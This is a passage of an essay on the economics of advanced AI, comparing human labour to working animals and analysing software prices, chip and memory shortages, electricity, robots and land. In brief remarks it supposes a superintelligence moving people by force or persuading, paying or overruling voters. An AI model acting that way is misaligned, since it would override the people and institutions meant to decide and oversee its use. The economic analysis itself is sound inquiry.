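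The $209 almond fee for a colony goes to the beekeeper. It comes to about a cent per bee for the season if the colony contains 20,000 bees. The bees get a hive, sugar syrup and treatment for mites. In 2025 a queen cost $22 and a small starter colony $130, according to USDA figures, and those prices stay low because beekeepers can breed more bees. When almond fees rise, each colony is worth more to its owner, so the bees may get better care.

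Insulin is an animal product that manufacturers learned to make without the animals. From the 1920s, drug companies extracted it from the pancreases of pigs and cattle, and needed about 8,000 pounds of glands to make a pound. In 1982 the American company Eli Lilly began selling human insulin made by genetically modified bacteria. It cost more than animal insulin at first, but it matched the insulin in a patient's own body and its supply didn't depend on how many animals were slaughtered. Animal insulin disappeared from American pharmacies over the next 25 years or so. It is now used mainly to treat pets, partly because a dog's insulin is identical to a pig's.

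The money for pig insulin went to meat packers and drug companies. The pigs were being slaughtered for meat anyway, and they got nothing for supplying a life-saving drug. Patients had no reason to care that their insulin came from a pig, except when impurities from the animal made them ill. Similarly, a business that buys a translation or a spreadsheet usually has no reason to care who or what produced it, unless that affects the quality.

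Buyers of animal art care who made it. In 2005 the London auction house Bonhams sold three paintings by a chimpanzee named Congo for £14,400. That year a canvas painted by eight elephants at a camp in Thailand sold for about $39,000. An art student could have imitated these works for the price of the paint, but the imitations would have been worth very little.

Congo had died in 1964, so he could not benefit from the sale. The elephants belonged to the camp, and trainers often guide an elephant's brushstrokes with small tugs on its ear, which makes it less clear whose work the buyer is getting. High prices also depend on rarity. A few animals have become famous for painting, but most elephants that earn money from visitors do so by giving rides or being on display.

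### Why people don't trade with ants

In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023), who studies AI risk, argues that ants could do many jobs people would gladly pay for, such as clearing pipes, mending cracks, detecting smoke inside walls and keeping other insects off crops. Farmers have used them for pest control since about the year 400. People couldn't get these benefits by force, since killing ants yields only their dirt and a few crumbs. Grace therefore rejects uselessness as the reason we don't trade with ants, an explanation people sometimes assume when they use the comparison to argue that a superintelligence would have no use for us.

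Grace estimates what it would cost to have ants clean the floor of a small cafeteria:

1. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms of food, or about $3 worth of sugar.
2. They might want more than that to give up foraging, so she allows $5.
3. A colony of meat ants can strip the carcass of a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, in about three weeks, which is roughly 70 grams a day.
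4. The crumbs on the cafeteria floor probably weigh less than a bread roll, or about 50 grams.

Light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour in the United States, so the ants would be cheaper if the job took a person more than nine minutes. The estimate is rough because Grace doesn't check that the colony that stripped the bandicoot had a million ants. Diners might also object to ants cleaning the floor. But floors are among the jobs where ants have the least advantage over people, and ants would be better suited to cleaning the inside of a pipe.

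Grace's own explanation is the lack of a common language. Nobody can tell a colony which floor to clean or offer it sugar for the job. Ants may also lack the concepts needed to trade, or the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. Very little communication would be enough to start. If we could tell the ants in a kitchen that leaving now would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain.

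People in parts of Africa trade with a wild bird, the greater honeyguide. The bird leads them to bees' nests, and they break open the nests, take the honey and leave wax for it to eat. Each side recognises the other's calls. Although the birds belong to nobody and can find nests more easily than people can, they don't get much of the proceeds. Hadza hunters in Tanzania often bury or burn the leftover comb, so that the bird stays hungry and leads them to another nest.

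Ants that could talk would face a similar problem, because they could get work but would earn little more than their keep. Suppose the cafeteria would otherwise pay a person $17.50 for half an hour's sweeping. A colony with no rivals might get almost that much. But ants are plentiful, and if several colonies wanted the job, the price would fall towards the $5 that makes it worthwhile for them.

The usual reason for not trading with ants is that we can't talk to them, and this wouldn't apply to AI and people, because AI can already talk to us. Some people reply that a superintelligence would be too far above us for real conversation. Grace doubts this matters, because two parties can make a useful deal without sharing all their concepts. For example, a deal as simple as "Go over there and we won't kill you" would help ants a lot.

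She also concedes that people may end up with less to offer AI than ants have to offer people. Ants can do many things that people can't, but at some point an AI may be able to do everything people can. She wonders whether an AI would go on trading with ants for longer than with people, since it could probably work out how to talk to ants. People might keep some small niches, even beside very powerful systems, until AI can match every human skill. After that, the main thing they could offer might be to get out of the way, which would be worth paying for only if moving them by force would cost more.

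### How far the comparison extends to superintelligence

Where an animal's work has kept its price, the reason is either that people can't yet copy it cheaply, as with pollination, or that buyers care where it came from, as with racehorses and the paintings of Congo the chimpanzee. Growers still use bees because engineers can't build a machine that flies, repairs itself, runs on nectar and reproduces. A superintelligence would be much better at engineering than we are, so the pollination market is poor evidence that human work would stay hard to copy. If human work kept a price in the long run, it would probably be because buyers wanted work done by a human.

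In all these cases except the honeyguide's, the payment goes to an owner. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that horses never chose to trade with people and had no way to refuse. A farmer whose horse did $2 worth of work on $1 of upkeep kept the other dollar. A person who owns herself keeps her whole wage and can turn down a bad offer. That is a great advantage while her work is worth more than her keep, but it doesn't raise the value of her work, just as freedom would not have enabled a horse in 1950 to earn the price of its hay on any farm in Iowa.

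Only people bought horse labour, so demand for it ended when they stopped. People, unlike horses, also hire each other, and they could go on doing so as long as they had land and equipment to work with or money to spend. The comparison with horses therefore fits people without land, equipment or money much better than it fits everyone else.

People pay for the work or products of only a few dozen of the millions of animal species, including bees, horses and dogs. We mostly ignore the rest until we want the land they live on. Looking only at working animals therefore gives too hopeful an idea of how a powerful buyer treats weaker neighbours.

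Finally, a superintelligence need not like what people like. People buy chimpanzee paintings partly because it delights them that a chimpanzee can paint, and they keep horses because they enjoy riding them and being around them. An AI that learned from human writing might become somewhat fond of human things, or it might be indifferent to them. Even if it were fond of them, it might not want very many of us, just as Americans still love horses but keep about a fifth as many as they did when they needed them.

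## What has happened to the price of software and other digital work

Software is the first skilled product that AI has made much cheaper to produce, so its market gives an early idea of what happens to prices and pay when machines become good at a job. Suppose a furniture shop wants its customers to be able to book a delivery slot online. The cost could depend on any of four prices:

- the price of the text an AI model writes, usually per million tokens
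- the price of a finished task, here a booking page that works, including failed attempts and somebody's time to check it
- the price of a software product, if the shop subscribes to a ready-made booking system
- the price of a programmer's hour, if the shop hires someone to build the page.

The price of AI text has fallen very fast. The other three prices also cover things that AI text doesn't provide, so they can fall much more slowly or even rise.

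### What AI's output costs

According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median list price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. Today's cheap models are also better than the expensive ones of 2023, so researchers try to compare prices at constant quality, and their estimates differ widely. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, look for the cheapest way to reach a given score on tests of maths, science and games. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) and *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimate the price of a token from a model of given ability.

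| What the estimate follows | Source | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed test score | Roodman and Bye | 92% (13-fold) |
| Price of a token at constant quality, from 2024 | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 71% |
| Price of a token at constant quality, January 2025 to July 2026 | Zhu | 40% |
| Average list price of the tokens customers used | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 17% |
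| List prices of models already on sale | Zhu | 7% |

AI companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, so a customer who stays with the old model saves very little. Many customers also spend part of any saving on better models, which is why the average price paid has fallen much less than the price of a fixed level of ability.

Prices fall fastest for abilities that AI has only just acquired. In January 2025 OpenAI released a model that could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but that this rate slows to 4.7-fold after two years. Cheaper hardware explains little of this, since chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, according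 to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). One reader of Roodman and Bye's article asked how much of the fall was a subsidy from investors, who have let AI companies run large losses.

Zhu's estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59% a year, and he finds no fall between January and July 2026. The estimate also depends on the tests he uses to measure ability. Some models may have seen the questions in training, and he finds a slower fall in prices when he leaves out the suspect tests.

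### What a finished task costs

Cheaper tokens don't make a task cheaper if the model uses enough extra tokens to cancel the saving. *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of 150 questions about electronic circuits, found that the cost of a fully correct answer to the same question had risen, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell. The cost of reaching a given overall score still fell sharply, because cheap models could now answer questions that used to need expensive ones. Similarly, *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that an open Chinese model beat GPT-4, the best system of 2024, on a set of office tasks at about a hundredth of the cost.

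A task that AI could already do two years ago now costs almost nothing, but customers may pay more than ever for the hardest tasks AI can do. Zhu's data don't show any fall in the price of a completed task at constant quality. But he had token counts for only a few of the cheapest models, all measured in mid-2026, so he couldn't test Roodman and Bye's result.

Failed attempts raise the cost of each software problem that AI fixes. In tests reported in *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026), AI agents tried to fix reported problems in existing software. An attempt cost $1.59 on average and succeeded 31.5% of the time, so each success cost about $5, including the failed attempts.

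Longer jobs cost far more. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) put the average at $10.80 a task at June prices. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), published in October, put it at $48.40, though it also tested newer and more expensive models. The strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, used $101 worth of tokens on each task it solved and $664 on each task it failed. If it solved half the tasks, each solution would cost $765, including the failures. A customer who knew when to give up could save most of that. The philosopher Toby Ord likewise points out that in earlier tests of AI agents, testers sometimes spent many times more than a model needed to reach its best performance.

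Somebody also has to check the result. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), which simulates teams of people and AI agents, assumes that a developer takes 32 to 48 minutes to review a change. If her time costs $60 an hour and a review takes 37 minutes, the total cost of the $5 fix is $42. If the AI were free, the total would still be $37, only 12% less. If she also had to read the failed attempts, it would be over $120. For this reason, another of Roodman and Bye's readers predicted that the cost of completed and checked work would fall much more slowly than the cost of reaching a given test score.

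### A company that doubled its output of code

In June 2025 a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally check before accepting, rose from an average of 21.2 per developer a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

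To find out how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and kept rising with use, to 46% above its earlier level. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 and reached everyone at once, so it could be due to better AI models or to something else. Two other statistical methods gave estimates of only 14% to 18% for the gain, but they tend to underestimate effects that grow over time.

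The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median code change grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. That limits the savings for established software companies, whose customers often depend on old code.

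Reviewers struggled to keep up. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each had twice as many to review. The company let AI do much of the checking. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, which suggests that quality hadn't suddenly collapsed, but this measure could miss faults that take years to show. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews with developers, found no sign that AI review solves the problem of volume. Teams may be turning to it because they already have too much to review.

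Doubling output also took far more AI. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, or from roughly $2 to $19 per pull request. $856 is still a small fraction of a developer's monthly salary, and these figures don't include the reviewers' time.

### More code than software

A pull request is only a step towards something a customer can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been about as active in the same week a year earlier. A comparison with developers not recorded as using AI at the time could have been misleading, because many of them were using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of three generations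 of tools, from programs that finish a line of code to agents that carry out a whole task alone.

| What the developers produced | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. At that elasticity, the Jones and Tonetti formula implies that if writing code made up half the cost of software, unlimited free code would raise output by only 26%.

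They also looked at four places where people get software: Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, most clearly on Apple's store and Chrome's. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four, and a growing share of them had almost no users. MIT Sloan's account of the research reports the same for downloads and user reviews.

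The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find the good ones. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which from their data. The stores also don't cover software that companies buy or write for their own use, where a new program can be worth a great deal even if it has only twenty users.

### Why software subscriptions can stay expensive

Long before AI, an extra copy of a program cost almost nothing to make. A subscription pays for writing the program and keeping it running, and often includes a large profit. Suppose the delivery-booking company has 1,000 customers who each pay $600 a year. It spends $150,000 of that $600,000 on writing new code. The rest covers fixing faults, security, servers, support, sales and profit. If AI halves the cost of new code, the company saves $75 per customer a year and could cut its price by an eighth.

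Competition could bring the price down further, because cheap code makes it easier to start a rival. But if a rival offers the same service for $200, the furniture shop saves $400 a year by switching, and it may have to spend $1,500 on moving its records, retraining staff and reconnecting its payment system, which would take almost four years to recover. The shop may also not trust a new company to keep its customers' addresses safe, or to still be in business in four years. Some products also have advantages that a rival can't copy by writing code, such as years of traffic data or being used by all the delivery firms already.

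The shop could also have an AI write its own booking page for $42, but it would then have to keep the page working whenever its payment company or its customers' browsers changed. He and colleagues report that their company's code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines in just over two years, and someone has to maintain all of it. Even so, a customer who could build a replacement is better placed to ask for a discount.

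A software company's market value can fall long before its prices do, because market value depends on the profits investors expect over many years. If investors expect a company to earn $100 million a year forever and want a 10% return, it is worth $1 billion. If they come to believe that AI will wipe out its profits after ten years, it is worth $614 million, even if it has not lost any customers or changed its prices. A fall in software shares is therefore evidence of what investors fear, but weak evidence of what software costs today.

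Official price statistics could also miss a fall in the cost of what software does. Zhu notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks the prices of the same consumer software products without adjusting for quality. If a new accounting program did twice as much for the same money, that method would record no change. For AI, the same approach gives an annual price fall of 7%, while Zhu finds 40%.

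### When cheaper software means more work for programmers

If software gets cheaper, people buy more of it. Whether programmers end up with more or less work depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. In the table, a small piece of custom software at first takes one hour of a programmer's time and costs $100. Then the price halves, and sales either triple or rise by a quarter.

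| | Before | Sales triple | Sales rise by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| Pieces sold | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,250 |
| Customers' total spending | $100,000 | $150,000 | $62,500 |
| Hours of programming, if each piece now takes half an hour | 1,000 | 1,500 | 625 |
| Hours of programming, if each piece now takes 12 minutes | 1,000 | 600 | 250 |

When sales triple, the elasticity is about 1.6, and when they rise by a quarter it is about 0.3. Spending grows whenever the elasticity is above 1. Programmers can still lose work when spending grows, although people often conclude that they are safe if demand for software is elastic enough. In the last row, customers spend half as much again on software, but programmers lose two-fifths of their hours because AI now does four-fifths of the work. A large part of the price pays for computing instead. Programmers keep all their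 hours only if sales grow by the same factor as the time per piece shrinks, which in this case is fivefold.

Sales are more likely to triple where customers have a long list of jobs that weren't worth doing at the old price. A hospital might want dozens of small programs to connect its records, rotas and equipment, but it wants only one payroll system, however cheap they become. Demand for phone apps looks more like demand for payroll systems, because people have limited time and attention, though the app-store figures measure use and not how sales respond to price.

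The company that He and colleagues studied is a more hopeful case. Between early 2025 and April 2026, its pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the average per developer rose 2.09-fold, so the number of people writing code must have grown by about half. Some of the additional people may have been managers who had gone back to programming. The company evidently had uses for more code and didn't respond to AI by making the same software with fewer people. But it was growing and had generous AI budgets, and other companies may behave differently.

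### What an hour of programming is worth

A programmer who doubles her output can become more or less valuable to her employer, depending on how far the value of each change falls. If she makes twice as many changes an hour and each is worth 30% less to the company, an hour of her work is worth 40% more, but if each is worth 60% less, the hour is worth 20% less. He et al. counted changes and Demirer et al. counted releases, so their results can't show whether an hour of work has gained or lost value. It is more likely to gain value where other work has to wait for the programmer's judgement, as it did for review at the company.

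This could favour experienced programmers, who are better at spotting an AI's mistakes. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study which found that AI had raised productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024. All of the gain came from experienced users, even though beginners used AI more. At He and colleagues' company, with later tools, the gain was 27% for ordinary engineers and 42% for senior ones, a difference that could be due to chance. AI may have become easier for beginners to use well, or the company may have trained them better. Employers also need beginners less if the simple jobs that used to train them now cost $5.

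Freelancers' prices can be a misleading guide to their pay because many of them charge by the project. Suppose a freelancer builds a website in 20 hours for $1,000, which is $50 an hour. With AI she needs only five hours and, for a while, earns $200 an hour. Once her rivals have the same tools, they underbid one another until the website costs perhaps $250, and she is back to $50 an hour. The price of a website has fallen by 75% and her hourly pay hasn't fallen at all, but she needs four times as many customers to work the same hours.

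A freelancer also has to compete with customers who use AI themselves, although in July 2026 even the best system failed at most real freelance projects. An employee is harder to replace this way because she does many different jobs and knows how the company's systems fit together, while a freelancer often sells a single, well-described piece of work.

### Books, pictures and translations

Output can grow much faster than it has in software when products can go on sale without review. Demirer and colleagues cite research by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who found that AI tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while their average quality fell. The time people have for reading didn't triple, so the average new book must now have fewer readers unless new books draw them from older books or other pastimes.

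Amazon and the image marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied already offered far more than anyone could look at. A customer who needs a picture of a bridge buys one, so having a hundred more to choose from may save her some money but won't make her buy more. Fixed demand like this is bad for the people who make the pictures, even if buyers get a better choice.

Translation is closer to programming, because a bad translation of a contract or a medicine label can do serious harm, so someone has to check it. If the translator from the first example in the opening section used to charge 12 cents a word and translate 2,500 words a day, she made $300 a day. If AI writes the first draft and she can correct 10,000 words a day, she can cut her price by three-quarters, to 3 cents a word, and still make $300. But unless customers want four times as many words translated, there won't be enough work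 for all the translators, and those without work will offer to do it for less than 3 cents. If customers decide that the AI draft is good enough for most purposes, they will stop paying for corrections.

### If AI also did the reviewing and upkeep

Human work around the code has done much to slow the fall in software prices. A superintelligence would check code better than any person and rarely make mistakes when writing it. In the example of the $42 fix, $37 paid for the reviewer and most of the remaining $5 for failed attempts. If AI succeeded on the first attempt for $1.59 and a second AI checked the work for the same amount, the fix would cost $3.18. Its price would then fall as fast as the price of computing, because the fix would require no human time.

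Upkeep and switching to other software would get cheaper in the same way. An AI could move the furniture shop's records to a new booking system overnight, test that everything still worked and reconnect the payments, so the shop would no longer keep paying $600 a year to avoid a $1,500 move. Software companies could keep high prices only if they had something a better programmer couldn't reproduce, such as private data, a licence, or a network that customers join because others use it. Many small programs might no longer be sold as products. The shop's AI could write the programs the shop needed each morning and delete them in the evening, and the shop would pay for computing instead of software.

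Software use might also grow much faster than it has in the app stores. People have limited time to try new apps, but AI agents could use software, not just write it, and their number could keep growing.

None of that extra demand would help programmers. In the table above, tripled sales made up for the halved time per piece because each piece of software still took someone half an hour. If a piece takes no human time, sales could rise a thousandfold without creating an hour of work. A hospital might still want a named person to take legal responsibility for its software, but one person can sign for many programs in a day.

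## Which scarce inputs would set the price of work

If no person had to write or check a program, its price would depend on the cost of the computing used to produce it, and the pay of anyone who could have written it instead would depend on that cost too.

If chips stay scarce, users bid up the price of an hour of AI work, which raises the most that a worker competing with AI can earn. Smith's argument depends on this. If chips become plentiful while land and fuel stay scarce, that worker's pay could fall below subsistence, as in Barnett's model. But if farms, power stations and houses multiply as fast as chips, even a few dollars an hour might buy more than the worker's pay does today.

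### Chips and memory

The supply of AI chips is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which some 16 million were running. It says the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

GPU rents rose anyway. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Posted prices were still rising in the autumn. IntuitionLabs found that Amazon's hourly rate for H100s booked in advance rose from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October.

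Prices did not rise for every chip. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı) tracks the prices that 75 providers post. From October 2024 to November 2026, the median hourly price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45, partly because better chips joined the group, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. A general shortage of computing would have raised the price of old chips too, so the shortage seems to be mainly of chips that run the latest models well.

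The shortage could get worse. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand grows about tenfold, judging by the tokens that Google and other providers process. Tokens are a rough measure of demand, because a small model uses far less computing per token than a large one.

Computing capacity could also become a glut. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) calculate that if a fifth of the capacity produced from 2025 to 2027 served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading AI developers' revenue will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it keeps growing fivefold a year. Unless other companies earn the difference, customers will have to spend far more than the trend suggests, or prices will fall by more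 than half.

How fast the supply of AI chips can respond depends heavily on memory. An AI chip consists of a processor and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data, joined by advanced packaging. Epoch AI finds that in 2025 the four largest chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor output. Factories could therefore switch from making phone processors to AI processors, but there was hardly any spare memory or packaging to go with them.

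Memory has risen from 52% of an AI chip's component cost in early 2024 to 63%, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. *The AI Memory Wall*, from the newsletter eli5defi, reports that Micron, one of three main suppliers, can fill only half to two-thirds of its orders and expects shortages to last beyond 2027.

The companies that make memory for AI chips also make it for phones, cars and game consoles. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that AI demand pushed up prices in all these industries in 2025. People were competing with AI for an input and paying more for it, much as Barnett's model predicts for land, though companies can build more memory factories.

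### Electricity

The International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* forecasts that world electricity demand will grow by 3.6% in 2026. Demand from data centres is growing much faster. It rose by 17% in 2025, and by 50% at AI-focused centres, according to the agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Chips get about 40% more efficient each year, so a 2.5-fold rise in the computing power sold means a 1.8-fold rise in the electricity it needs.

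The International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook has data centres using 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of memory, packaging and power equipment to hold back growth.

More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including power plants, storage and data centres, are waiting for a grid connection, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. New rules and better grid technology could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of them. Some American developers are building their own gas-fired plants instead of waiting, and Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that turbine orders for data centres rose 70%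 in 2025.

Electricity became more expensive to generate in many regions in 2026, but the IEA attributes this to a war in the Middle East that disrupted gas supplies. The increase is therefore little evidence of whether AI companies are outbidding other users.

Rising electricity prices could hurt households long before they slowed AI, because the owners of AI chips could afford to pay much more for power. A chip draws about 1,000 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts a data centre's total draw at about twice that of its chips. A one-gigawatt centre costs $0.9 billion a year to run, which would be about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour if it all went on electricity. At that price, a chip that rents for $5.45 an hour uses 20 cents' worth of power an hour. If electricity became ten times more expensive, the owner would pay $2 an hour and still have good reason to keep the chip running. The daily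 bill of a household using 30 kilowatt-hours a day would rise from $3 to $30.

### What an hour of AI work costs

These figures are enough for a rough estimate of what it would cost to replace an hour of human work at a screen:

1. By Epoch AI's estimate, the 3.4 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation sold by the end of 2025 could write 500 million tokens a second running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model. This assumes long tasks, in which the model reads 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes. Each chip then writes 147 tokens a second.
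2. If an agent writes 35 tokens a second, one chip can run about four agents.
3. A recent chip rents for $5.45 an hour, including about 20 cents for power.
4. Each agent's share is about $1.25 for the chip and 5 cents for power.

| Price of chips | Chip cost | Power cost | Cost of an AI hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | $0.62 | $0.05 | $0.67 |
| As in November 2026 | $1.25 | $0.05 | $1.30 |
| Double | $2.50 | $0.05 | $2.55 |

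The weakest step in the estimate is the assumption that an agent gets as much done in an hour as a person. If the job takes ten agents, or ten attempts, the cost is $13. If the agent needs only 25,000 tokens of background instead of 128,000, one chip can run 50 agents and the hour costs 11 cents. Stronger models may also cost more to run. At Fable 5.2's list price, the 126,000 tokens that an agent writes in an hour would cost $5, not counting any charge for the tokens it reads.

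The top row is probably closest to the long-run cost with present technology. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build. Spreading that over five years and adding the running costs gives about $2 per chip-hour. AI companies that rent by the gigawatt pay $10 to $13 billion a year, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast. That is roughly $2.30 to $3 per chip-hour. If the shortage ended, the price of an AI hour might therefore settle at 50 to 70 cents.

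If AI could do every screen job at these prices, Restrepo's limit on pay would be far below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Chips would have to become almost six times as expensive for an hour of AI work to cost that much. That might well happen, because employers would suddenly want many more chips than exist. Blackwell chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so all the world's AI chips together could run about 36 million such agents. Working nonstop, they would work as many hours as 150 million full-time workers, or about 4% of the world's workforce. If an hour of AI work were worth $30 to employers, a chip running four agents could earn about $125 an hour, over 20 times its present rent.

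Chips that scarce could keep pay from falling, but at 3.4-fold growth a year, AI hours would match human hours within three years of the end of 2025. The earlier estimate, based on the computing power of the brain, gave seven years. Neither date is reliable, since in another Epoch AI calculation, counting AI workers by tokens gave about 500 times as many as counting them by brain operations.

Electricity might slow this down. Four agents running day and night on one chip work as many hours as about 18 full-time workers, so matching the world's 3.5 billion workers would take 200 million chips. Those chips would draw 400 gigawatts, more than a tenth of all the electricity the world now uses.

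### Robots

Much of the world's work is physical, and the supply of robots for it has grown slowly. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 540,000 industrial robots installed in factories in 2024, hardly more than in 2021. But prices for human-shaped robots have fallen. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree listed one at $16,000 in 2024 and a smaller one at $5,900 in 2025.

An hour of a robot's time is already cheap. Binder's $30,000 robot would cost $1.14 an hour, excluding power and repairs, if it worked around the clock for three years. Yet Anthropic found robots cost-competitive for only 0.3% of American job tasks, which suggests that companies buy few robots because there are many tasks robots can't do.

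If a superintelligence could supply the skill that robots lack, demand for them would jump and factories would take years to catch up. Memory could be a bottleneck again. Micron's chief executive expects a humanoid robot to need ten times as much memory as a partly self-driving car, or about 3 terabytes by eli5defi's estimate. A million such robots would need nearly four times as much memory as all 3.4 million Blackwell chips contain, though the memory would be less specialised. Until the robots arrived, manual workers could earn far more per hour than an hour of AI work costs.

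### Land and local consent

The supply of land doesn't grow, and its price has been rising slowly. The US Department of Agriculture put the average value of American farmland at $4,350 an acre in 2025, about 4% more than a year earlier.

Data centres take up little land, but supplying their power could take much more. A solar farm produces around 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, so a gigawatt takes 100 square kilometres. The 400 gigawatts needed to match the world's workforce would take 40,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Switzerland and equal to about 0.25% of the world's cropland. At that scale, AI would barely affect the price of food. After six more doublings, which might take about a decade at Binder's pace, the panels would cover an area equal to a sixth of all cropland.

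Permission to build data centres is already becoming harder to get. By CNBC's count, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres on 3 November 2026. They sided against the data centres in nearly all of them, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

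Developers may be able to pay towns to accept data centres. If a gigawatt data centre rents for $10 billion a year, its developer could pay 1% of that to a town of 10,000 people, or $10,000 a year for each resident. Residents who held out for such a payment would share in the income from AI without working for it. If the town refused the data centre, it would help to keep chips scarce, but only slightly, because the developer could build elsewhere.

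### Which limits invention could relax

Human engineers are already getting much more work out of each chip and each watt. In Nvidia's own measurements, its Vera Rubin system did up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the previous system (Koparkar, 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). At that rate, matching the world's workforce would take 13 gigawatts instead of 400. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold.

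Some of the easy gains are nearly used up. Chips have become faster partly by calculating with less precise numbers, which have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. But physics leaves a lot of room for improvement. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while an H100 chip uses 700. A superintelligence could probably find designs that need far less memory and power than today's.

A superintelligence would still have to get new chip factories built. The machines that print the finest chip patterns weigh 165 tons, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them. Better designs could shorten construction, but the first new factory would have to use existing equipment.

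New power sources could relax the limit on energy, but only up to a point, because all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much energy from sunlight as people use. If energy use grew 60-fold, all from nuclear fusion, the heat alone would eventually warm the planet by about 2°C. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that level of use within six years. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat but take up land. Moving industry into space would avoid both problems, though it would take time and a lot of equipment.

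Invention can also reduce the land needed to produce some goods. Microbes that use electricity to make protein would need much less land than wheat does, but they would make food depend more on energy. But no invention can fit more homes on the same seafront without crowding it.

Laws and votes are a different kind of limit, because better chips do not change what a town has decided. A superintelligence might still persuade voters, pay them or overrule them.

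This ordering is bad for wages. Shortages of chips and robots support pay, but they are the easiest for a superintelligence to end, while shortages of land and eventually energy, which lower pay, are among the hardest. The main exception is a legal limit on computing, which would support pay as long as governments enforced it.

### Prices that would favour each view

Chip rents are easy to track, but they can be a misleading guide to the price of AI work because the amount of work each chip does also changes. If rents rise by 40% while each unit of computing power does 1.8 times as much agent work, as Li's figures imply, an hour of AI work gets about a fifth cheaper. A worker who competes with AI is then worse off, even though chips cost more to rent.

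| View | Price movements that would favour it | What happened in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative advantage keeps people in well-paid work | An AI hour stays expensive compared with food, housing and power | Chip rents rose, but chips did more work |
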